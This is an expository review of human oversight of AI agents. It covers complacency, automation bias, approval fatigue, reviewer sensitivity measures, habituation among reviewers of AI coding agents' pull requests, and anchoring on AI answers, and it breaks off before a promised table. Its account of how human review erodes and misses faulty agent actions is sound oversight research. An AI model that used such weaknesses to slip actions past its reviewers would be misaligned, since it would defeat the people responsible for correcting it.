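# What keeps human reviewers able to notice and refuse bad AI actions: traits, habits, role design and rotation

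## What an independent reviewer does, and how the job fails

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the reviewer, checks what an automated system produces or does and can stop it. The reviewer is called the "operator" in older studies, mostly of cockpits and process plants. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Reviewers increasingly check the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as editing files or sending messages. A reviewer is independent if they can use their own judgement to tell an agent's bad actions from its good ones, and can refuse the bad ones.

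Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that totals each member's account from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code passes the automated checks, and the agent submits it for approval. But the function treats a refund like a cancellation and skips it, so a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund shows a total of $40 instead of zero. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave this task and five like it to 36 people who knew at least basic Python, and warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 71 cases the code was faulty but passed the checks, and participants repaired the fault in 28 of them.

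A coding agent's own passing tests are weaker evidence of correct code than they look. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, 52.7 per cent of the work stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed a hidden set of acceptance tests, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages. Yet some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) used test results as guarantees that code was correct.

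To stop the billing error, a reviewer has to do five things. First, they have to open the code or run something themselves rather than read the agent's summary. Second, they have to decide what the function should return. Third, they have to know enough to see the fault. A test with a cancelled charge would give the right result, so they will notice the error only if they pair a charge with an equal refund, or read the refund line and understand it. Fourth, they have to refuse the request even though every check has passed and a colleague may be waiting. Fifth, they have to be able to do all this again six months later, on the five-hundredth request.

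In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check in some way. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in five cases, participants had produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they ask whether reviewers have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly.

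### How each part of the job breaks

Reviewers can fail at monitoring through automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a 1993 experiment that supplied the first empirical evidence of it. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation detected over 70 per cent of engine faults when they did the monitoring by hand, but far fewer when automation handled the engines while they steered and managed fuel. When their only task was to supervise the automation, they showed no such drop, which suggests that the other tasks had drawn their attention away.

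Automation bias is following a wrong automated recommendation, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. In both, the machine's answer replaces the reviewer's own judgment. In the paper's starkest example, which did not involve AI, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software fault. The literature does not clearly separate automation bias from complacency. For example, a reviewer who misses an error because no alarm sounded may well have stopped looking some time before.

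Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it. A deskilled reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize an error. A deskilled developer may study the refund line carefully, without deferring to the agent, and still not see what is wrong with it.

Approval fatigue is approving requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones, so a reviewer who starts out careful doesn't stay careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though they reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50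 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result, but the sample is large and the decline is steep.

None of the four terms covers the reviewer who sees an error and lets it pass. Paperwork can cause this failure to refuse. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and doubts they could explain their decision well, has a reason to leave the machine's answer alone.

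### Why supervising a machine erodes the skill it needs

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known account of deskilling, describes process plants and flight decks. Engineers there automated what they could and left the operator to watch the automatic systems and take over when they failed.

Taking over from an automated process requires skill, and skill decays without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again without knowing it. Yet the operator has to step in when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than ordinary running does. Knowledge also fades without use, because people readily recall only what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge also pointed out that the people who monitored the first automated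 plants had once run them by hand, and relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge thought that a reviewer who only raises the alarm, and never takes over, still faces these problems. To notice that a process is going wrong, the monitor has to know how it should be going. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and on more factors than any person can, no person can follow its decisions in real time, and Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task." The monitor can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which means relying on the human judgement that the company had found inadequate.

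Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The systems that rarely need human help might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies and examples, with no experiment of its own, and some of it applies poorly to reviewing AI agents. A code reviewer has no manual skill to lose, such as a feel for a valve, and can usually spend an hour on a doubtful change, while a pilot has only seconds. But the argument about knowledge applies almost completely, because a developer who no longer writes billing code has few chances to learn how it goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to agents in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer."

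### What a reviewer needs besides skill

A skilled reviewer can still be useless if nobody acts on their refusals. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet all of them:

- Causal power. The person can really change what the system does, or what follows from it. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default.
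- Epistemic access. The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to pick an action that would avert it. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control. The person can decide on any course open to them and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep removes this, and so does a shift spent overseeing driverless cars that is so uneventful that any normal mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions. The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

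Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. So a company cannot make a reviewer responsible just by putting their name on the approval. If the reviewer had no working way to stop the action, or no chance of understanding it, someone else is morally responsible.

In the billing case, the developer who accepts the code has the power to reject it, is awake, and presumably wants the totals to be right. But they lack epistemic access, even with the file open, because that condition depends on what a person knows, not on what they could look up. The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not measurement, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague so that they fit different jobs. The conditions also describe a person at one moment, and a reviewer who meets all four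 in January may fail two by June. Sterz and colleagues allow for this when they cite "learned carelessness", the habit that grows when a person neglects to check and nothing bad happens for a while.

An employer can help reviewers meet these conditions through traits, habits and role design. Traits are stable differences between people, such as personality, reasoning ability or a general trust in machines, so an employer can only select for them. Habits are ways of working that an employer can train, such as writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's. Role design is everything the employer decides directly about the job, namely authority, incentives, workload and who reviews whom.

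These categories are harder to separate in practice. Sterz and colleagues list conscientiousness, exhaustion and motivation together as individual factors, but only conscientiousness is a trait. Exhaustion feels personal, but it results largely from working hours, which are part of role design. Judging before seeing the AI's answer can be one careful person's habit, or a rule that the software enforces by hiding the answer until the reviewer has typed something. The remedy has to fit the cause of the failure. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and hiring more conscientious staff while keeping those targets is the wrong remedy.

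### Refusing often is not independence

Reviewers are better judged by their catch rate and false refusal rate than by how often they refuse. The catch rate is the share of bad actions a reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of good actions they refuse. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B refuses one action in ten at random, stopping about 2 bad actions and 98 good ones. Reviewer C refuses 14 bad actions and 20 good ones, so C refuses less often than B but catches more bad actions.

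| Reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 980 (0%) | 98.0% | undefined |
| B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 88.4% | 0 |
| C | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 of 980 (2%) | 97.4% | about 2.6 |

B refuses about three times as often as C but is nearly worthless as a reviewer. Only 2 of B's 100 refusals were right, the same share of bad actions as in the whole queue, so B's refusals were no better than chance. The column of correct decisions is just as misleading. It puts A, who did no reviewing, slightly ahead of C, because a reviewer can score very well by agreeing with everything when bad actions are rare.

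The sensitivity column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people perceive something from how ready they are to report it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory supposes that every action leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion about good actions follows a bell curve, and suspicion about bad actions follows a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The two rates are enough to calculate it:

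d' = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(2%) is about −2.05. For C, 0.52 − (−2.05) gives about 2.6. B's two terms are equal, so the result is 0, as it would be at any rate of random refusal. A's figure is undefined because z(0%) has no finite value. This is appropriate, since someone who never refuses might be unable to spot errors or might see every one and keep quiet.

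The threshold is the amount of suspicion at which a reviewer refuses, and it can change while sensitivity stays the same. If C began refusing on slighter suspicion, C could catch 18 of the 20 bad actions but would also refuse about 97 good ones. That is almost exactly B's number of false refusals, but C would stop nine times as many bad actions. If C refused only when nearly certain, C would catch 10 bad actions and refuse only about 5 good ones. C's ability to tell bad from good is the same in both cases.

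Which threshold is best depends on what mistakes cost, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out. In the standard model, the reviewer should refuse once the evidence is this many times likelier to come from a bad action than from a good one:

(good actions ÷ bad actions) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a bad approval)

There are 49 good actions here for every bad one. C's original threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 7, which is ideal if a bad approval does about seven times as much harm as a needless refusal. If it does 49 times as much, the lower threshold for refusing, which catches 18, is better. Refusals can do harm beyond causing delay. Kahn and colleagues describe a case from the US Navy's Aegis weapons system in which a bias against the automation led to harm.

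The model fits real queues only loosely, because it uses a single bell curve for all bad actions when some are glaring and others nearly invisible. Bad actions are also rare, so measured catch rates are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent.

Even so, the distinction changes how to read the figures. The 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that anyone stopped reading, because most of those prompts were probably harmless. The 13.6 per cent catch rate is much more worrying. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, 3 per cent of the time, their pooled sensitivity was only about 0.8. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is harder to interpret, because Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the testers. They may have become worse at spotting a dangerous command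 as the session went on, or they may have spotted it about as well but needed stronger evidence before refusing.

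## Who keeps watching a system that is almost always right

Anthropic's paid testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and people who review AI agents mostly work under the same conditions. Bad actions are rare, the reviewer usually has other work to do, and the agent has been right many times before. Each of these draws the reviewer's attention away from the agent. Researchers measured this effect in simulated cockpits long before anyone reviewed an AI agent.

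### How attention leaves a reliable system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the flight simulation that first showed complacency. Forty people each did four half-hour sessions. For some, the automation caught a steady share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using the steady automation caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose automation kept changing. *Individual-differences in monitoring failures of automation* reports the same difference in 24 people who were not pilots.

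The volunteers seem to have relaxed because the automation was predictable, and probably not just because it was good, since some of the steady automation was consistently poor. But quality also matters. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

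The drop disappeared when the volunteers had nothing else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete for a person's attention. Eye-tracking studies fit this account. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two research teams tried moving that display to the centre of the screen, but this didn't solve the problem. A reviewer can have the agent's code open and still be thinking about their own code.

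The same thing happens in real aircraft. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 incidents from a US aviation reporting system. The main problem was failure to monitor, most frequently because another task had distracted the crew. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines jet crashed near Miami in clear weather. The crew had been concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

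Giving reviewers nothing to do but review carries its own risk, because people with too little to do can also lose attention. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload falls. In the 1993 experiment, the people with the least to do detected failures very well, which supports giving reviewers no other work and counts against the simplest version of this theory. But half an hour of an unfamiliar game is a poor model of a working day. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study of pilots flying simulated landing approaches. When the automation did more and the pilots had no interaction with it, their minds drifted to unrelated matters, although they could have used the time to plan ahead. In other studies that Gouraud and colleagues collected, people's minds wandered for between 24 and 60 per cent of the time. So both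 busy and idle reviewers can stop watching, and the decline of attention within a shift makes this worse.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment that found a strong positive correlation between how often a signal appeared and how likely people were to detect it. So when an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewer can miss a larger share of them, even if the reviewer is as able as before.

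Reviewers catch a smaller share of bad actions when bad actions are rarer, partly because the best threshold for refusing is higher. Reviewer C from the earlier example faced one bad action in 50 and caught 70 per cent of the bad ones. Suppose the agent improves until only one action in 500 is bad, while a bad approval still does about seven times as much harm as a needless refusal. To follow the best threshold, C now needs evidence about ten times as strong before refusing. C's catch rate falls to about 35 per cent, even though C's sensitivity is still 2.6. At one bad action in 5,000, the catch rate falls to about 10 per cent.

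C's rule keeps the total harm from mistakes as low as possible, given how much harm each mistake does, so C isn't being lazy by following it. The rule fails when the reviewer misjudges those harms. When one action in 500 is bad, C's original threshold is right if a bad approval does about 70 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That ratio seems modest if the bad approval deletes a production database. Few reviewers do this arithmetic, but a person whose last 200 suspicions were all groundless will tend to raise their threshold anyway.

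Reviewers may also stop searching sooner. Someone who has found nothing in the last 200 changes has learned that a short look is enough, but it finds fewer faults. Shorter searches lower reviewers' sensitivity, on top of the rise in their threshold for refusing, so they would need to search for longer as well as refuse on slighter suspicion.

### What past success does to trust

Bhana's *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* describes an experiment in which people flew a desktop simulator while watching several displays for a single failure. As they gained experience with the system and came to trust it, they monitored it less well. A failure does not always restore attention. Gawron summarises experiments by Victor Riley in which students used an automated aid as much after it had failed as before. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third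 kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing.

People do respond to the kind of error they have seen. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid for a drone-monitoring task. Some versions of the aid tended to miss dangers and others tended to raise false alarms. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount. But people acted on alarms more readily when the aid was prone to misses, and relied more on the absence of an alarm when it was prone to false alarms. Many teams now run an automated check before human review, and this result suggests a risk in making that check very sensitive. If it flags a lot, reviewers may learn to ignore its flags and to assume that anything unflagged is safe.

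Nobody in these simulators could be hurt, and Riley argued that people watch more closely when an error has serious consequences. Some of the airline pilots Bhana surveyed said they deliberately cross-checked the automation because they feared the consequences of a mistake. But the crew near Miami crashed despite the high stakes, and most of what a coding agent proposes has low stakes anyway.

Watching a good system less can also be sensible. A reviewer who skims an agent's spelling corrections may be using their time well. This makes it hard to interpret what happens when real reviewers get used to an agent.

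### How reviewers of agent-written code change with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, all on public projects with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

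| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22 per cent and the number of words by 28 per cent. A less extreme comparison, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, shows approvals rising from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Even at the end, the reviewers approved fewer than half of the requests. Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the change: the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they had too much work, or they had stopped looking carefully out of habit.

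Yu and colleagues favour habit over well-founded trust as the explanation, mainly because the more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their commenting tended to fall (correlation −0.556). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate stayed level commented about as much. The researchers argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reason would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

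That argument relies on comments, which are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers write comments when they find something to question. If the code improved, a reviewer who was just as careful as before would approve more and comment less, which is the same pattern. Some of the correlation is also built in, because GitHub records each review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment, and a reviewer who switches from commenting to approving will usually write less.

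The other evidence against justified trust is suggestive at best. The typical pull request did not get smaller, but a change can stay the same size and contain fewer faults. Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and once Yu and colleagues allowed for this experience, approvals hardly rose over time. This is evidence against the agents simply improving month by month, but people may also learn which tasks to give an agent and so receive better code as they gain experience. Among the 108 people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of the agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But the agents' makers all released updates during 2025, and few of these reviewers had done enough reviews of each agent to support a firm comparison.

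Yu and colleagues also compared agents' pull requests with human ones in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' requests and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. By June the human figure had fallen to 29.1 per cent, and the agents' figure was about ten points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become lenient about everything, but better agents could still explain the divergence.

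The evidence that workload led reviewers to approve more is that the typical time between a pull request opening and its review arriving rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. If a growing backlog had pushed people into approving, longer delays should have gone with more approvals, but the average correlation between the two was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance.

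The study shows that reviewers changed, but it can't show that they got worse. That would require knowing how many faults there were to find, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. A rising approval rate could therefore mean that reviewers were missing more faults or that the agents were writing better code.

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent also approve its actions automatically more often, but they interrupt it more often too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approve every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent, where a turn is one stretch of work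 from when the agent starts until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), while 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The comparison may also partly be between different kinds of people, since those who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay.

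Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some evidence that reviewers' trust can be justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They watched less as the agent got better, as sensible reviewers would.

Other users gave up step-by-step review more broadly. According to the company's later account of its automated check, 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. These users can still interrupt the agent, but only if they happen to be watching.

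### Whether some people are better at watching

Yu and colleagues found that 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving with experience, 28 per cent became less approving, and the rest did not change. Some of that spread is chance, since the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. The differences still raise the question of whether an employer could identify in advance who will keep watching.

#### Complacency potential

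Complacency potential is a person's tendency to monitor automation too little, as measured by a questionnaire. The original version, from the early 1990s, mostly measures how much people trust particular machines. For one item, respondents say whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

In a 2001 experiment that Gawron summarises, 40 students filled in this questionnaire and then did two 40-minute sessions of simulated flight tasks. The half with the higher scores were worse at spotting automation failures and at steering, which they did by hand. This fits poorly with the idea that they were complacent, because people who neglect the automation in favour of manual work should do the manual work at least as well as the others. The high scorers may instead have been less able or less interested. In the thesis *An Examination of Individual Differences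 in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries (2001) also concludes that personality affects who becomes complacent. But DeVries co-authored the 2001 experiment and tested the same three traits, so the thesis probably reports the same data and should not count as a replication.

The German Aerospace Centre selects pilots and air traffic controllers, so it had a practical use for such a measure. Its researchers built an air traffic simulation and recorded people's eye movements as they monitored it. In *The effect of complacency potential on human operators' monitoring behavior in aviation* (2011), they report that technology-related complacency had no effect.

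Merritt and colleagues then tested the old questionnaire on 475 people recruited online, though they had only 12 of its original 16 items. The answers did not group as its designers had described. The total score had almost no correlation (−0.08) with how closely people said they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy.

The team also wrote ten new items. Five of them ask about monitoring itself, for example whether "constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". People who were more dismissive of monitoring said they would monitor less, with a correlation of −0.38. (The −0.42 in the paper's abstract is a regression coefficient, which adjusts for the other scores.) That is a respectable figure for a short questionnaire, but some link was to be expected, because someone who has just called monitoring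 a waste of time is unlikely to say a few minutes later that they would do it constantly. The result shows that people are fairly consistent in what they say about monitoring, but not that they do what they say. Merritt and colleagues called for tests that use eye tracking or measure how long people take to notice a failure. An employer should want to see such results before using the scale to choose reviewers.

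#### Personality

In *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*, Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) measured the Big Five personality traits in 48 people, then recorded their brain activity by EEG while they did simulated cockpit tasks. People low in conscientiousness, high in openness to experience or low in agreeableness were more likely to become complacent. Extraversion and neuroticism made no significant difference.

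The result for conscientiousness is easy to believe, but the one for openness is more interesting, because open people tend to be curious and a manager might hire a curious person to question an AI's work. Perhaps curious people are more engaged by a hard problem and less engaged by a quiet screen. If so, the people who watch well may not be the ones who think well about what they see. Need for cognition, a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking, raises a similar question about how reviewers judge an AI's answer.

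But 48 people are too few to settle this. Links between personality and behaviour are often weak, with correlations of around 0.2. An experiment of this size would detect a link that weak only about a quarter of the time. It would also exaggerate any such link it did detect, because a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant in a sample this size. Yuan and colleagues also collected complacency questionnaires, task scores and EEG recordings, and measuring more outcomes makes it more likely that a trait will correlate with one of them by chance.

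The German study gives only indirect support for conscientiousness. It found that conscientiousness changed how strongly a person's monitoring predicted their performance when they later took manual control. This does not show that conscientious people monitor better, so it does not replicate Yuan and colleagues' result. Conscientiousness is probably the safest of the five traits to look for in a reviewer, though mostly because it is useful in nearly any job.

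#### Boredom and attention

In one experiment that Bhana cites, people who were easily bored began to do worse on a watching task much sooner than others. Bhana then surveyed 273 pilots at a large US airline about their boredom proneness and how often they had lapses such as failing to cross-check the automation. The correlation between the two was 0.18. If the airline had hired only the less boredom-prone half, about 56 per cent of them would have been in the half that reported fewer lapses, compared with 50 per cent if it had picked pilots at random. Because the pilots were reporting on themselves, the survey does not establish that easily bored pilots miss more.

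The pilots' reported boredom on most flights was a better guide than their general tendency to get bored, with a correlation of 0.31. This suggests that the job matters as much as the person. Gouraud and colleagues note that Cummings and colleagues, known for studies of people supervising drones, have warned that higher levels of automation may increase boredom. To relieve boredom, nearly all the pilots chatted with colleagues, 85 per cent read, and one ate pistachios on overnight flights. Some of these remedies have a drawback, because a pilot absorbed in a book has taken on a task that competes with monitoring the flight.

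The 2001 experiment also included a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention, such as failing to notice signposts. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with complacency potential and 0.72 with boredom proneness. Correlations this high suggest the three questionnaires largely measured one thing in these students, perhaps how scatterbrained they thought they were. An employer would learn little more from giving candidates all three than from giving them one. The experiment links this tendency to missed failures only through the complacency scores, and only in 40 people.

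People vary in sustained attention, the ability to keep concentrating on a dull task, but selecting reviewers for it can help only so much. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies which found that nobody can sustain attention efficiently for hours. Working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind and update them, may also matter. A reviewer needs it to remember what an agent was supposed to do while reading what it did, and would need more of it with other work in progress. But this reasoning from the demands of the job does not show that people with better working memory catch more of an agent's errors.

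Watching people do the job is more promising than giving them questionnaires. The German Aerospace Centre built its simulator partly to tell good monitors from poor ones by their eye movements. An employer could similarly give candidates an hour of realistic agent output containing a few serious faults and count how many they catch. The result may not predict how well someone monitors in the sixth month, when the agent has been right thousands of times, so the employer would have to repeat the test on the job.

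## Who questions the AI's answer, and whether judging first helps

A reviewer can read every line of a file and still approve a bad action because they saw the AI's answer first. Psychologists call this anchoring. People's judgements stay too close to the first value or answer they saw, even when they know it may be wrong.

In the billing example, the developer sees the agent's function before deciding what a correct one would do. They then ask whether it is reasonable to skip refunds, instead of asking what a refund should do to the total. They look for reasons and find one, since a refund is not something the member owes. They stop once the code seems acceptable, which usually takes less work than finding the right answer. Because they have thought about it, the conclusion feels like their own.

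When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves someone. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, ask again, and work out the weight *w* that the person gave to the advice:

final answer = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

Suppose an insurance assessor would have valued a damaged roof at $10,000, the AI's figure is $20,000, and the assessor settles on $16,000. Then *w* is 0.6. Calculating how far the AI moved the assessor requires the assessor's own estimate, and they never form one if the AI's figure is on the screen from the start.

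Even experts can fail to reject a computer's wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms with a computer's help failed to overrule its wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. In another study, physicians interpreted electrocardiograms more accurately when the computer's advice was correct, but when it was sometimes wrong, they did far worse than they would have without it.

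In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe a more extreme failure than anchoring, which they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any thought of their own. An anchored reviewer still weighs the answer, though from a bad starting point.

### Three experiments with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave gave seven short puzzles to 1,372 people, which produced 9,593 trials. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

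Many participants could consult a ChatGPT assistant beside the puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time. The table shows the share of puzzles people got right in the first and third experiments.

| | Alone | With accurate AI | With faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
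| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, run in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. The second group consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. This is a catch rate of about 20 per cent and a false refusal rate of about 7 per cent, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.6. Their average confidence was also higher than that of the people who worked alone (77 against 65 per cent), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

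The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the AI's influence. People who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the assistant's wrong answer was the one intuition suggests, so many who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure of the harm, but it includes people who never opened the assistant. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave looked separately at people who had consulted it at least twice. Without a time limit, they got 20.4 per cent of puzzles right when the AI was faulty, compared with 46.9 per cent for people who had no AI. The frequent users scored no lower than the others on a short intelligence test, so weaker ability probably doesn't explain the gap.

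#### Time pressure

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy without the AI was 32.6 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. Despite the time limit, they consulted the AI on fewer puzzles (49.9 against 53.9 per cent) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 against 74.6 per cent).

The time limit mainly stopped people from working out the right answer. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty assistant rejected its answer and gave the correct one 19.7 per cent of the time. Under time pressure, they did so only 6.2 per cent of the time, and another 13.8 per cent of the time they rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. A reviewer who only has to block a bad action can do so without knowing the right answer, but the refusal is harder to defend if the reviewer cannot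 say what the agent should have done.

#### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2 against 87.6 per cent). They had not just become more suspicious, because their sensitivity, which measures how well they told correct answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, against 0.3 in the other group.

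Yet their results still depended heavily on whether the AI was right. People with pay and feedback scored 35.5 points higher with accurate AI than with faulty AI, and people without them scored 37.8 points higher. Those with pay and feedback also did much better alone. Compared with working alone, faulty AI lowered their accuracy by about 19 points and the other group's by about 12. Pay and feedback seem to have made people think harder about every puzzle, but didn't do much to protect them against the AI in particular.

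The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback produced the effect, because everyone who got one also got the other. This matters to employers, who can pay for accuracy fairly easily but often can't tell a reviewer the same day whether an approval was a mistake.

#### How far puzzles resemble review

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their puzzles test a specific form of reasoning. The puzzles need no professional knowledge, and little depends on the result. The assistant was wrong half the time, much more often than an agent that a company would deploy. Real reviewers could therefore trust their agent more than these participants trusted the assistant, and with better reason. The assistant's wrong answer was also always the one a participant was likely to give by mistake. An agent's mistakes will sometimes look odd to a person, which makes them easier to catch.

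So the 14-point drop doesn't tell us how large the effect would be in a code review or a claims office. The direction of the effect is more certain, because physicians reading electrocardiograms showed the same pattern in their own field.

### Which people resisted the AI

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table shows how each score related to people's behaviour across the three experiments.

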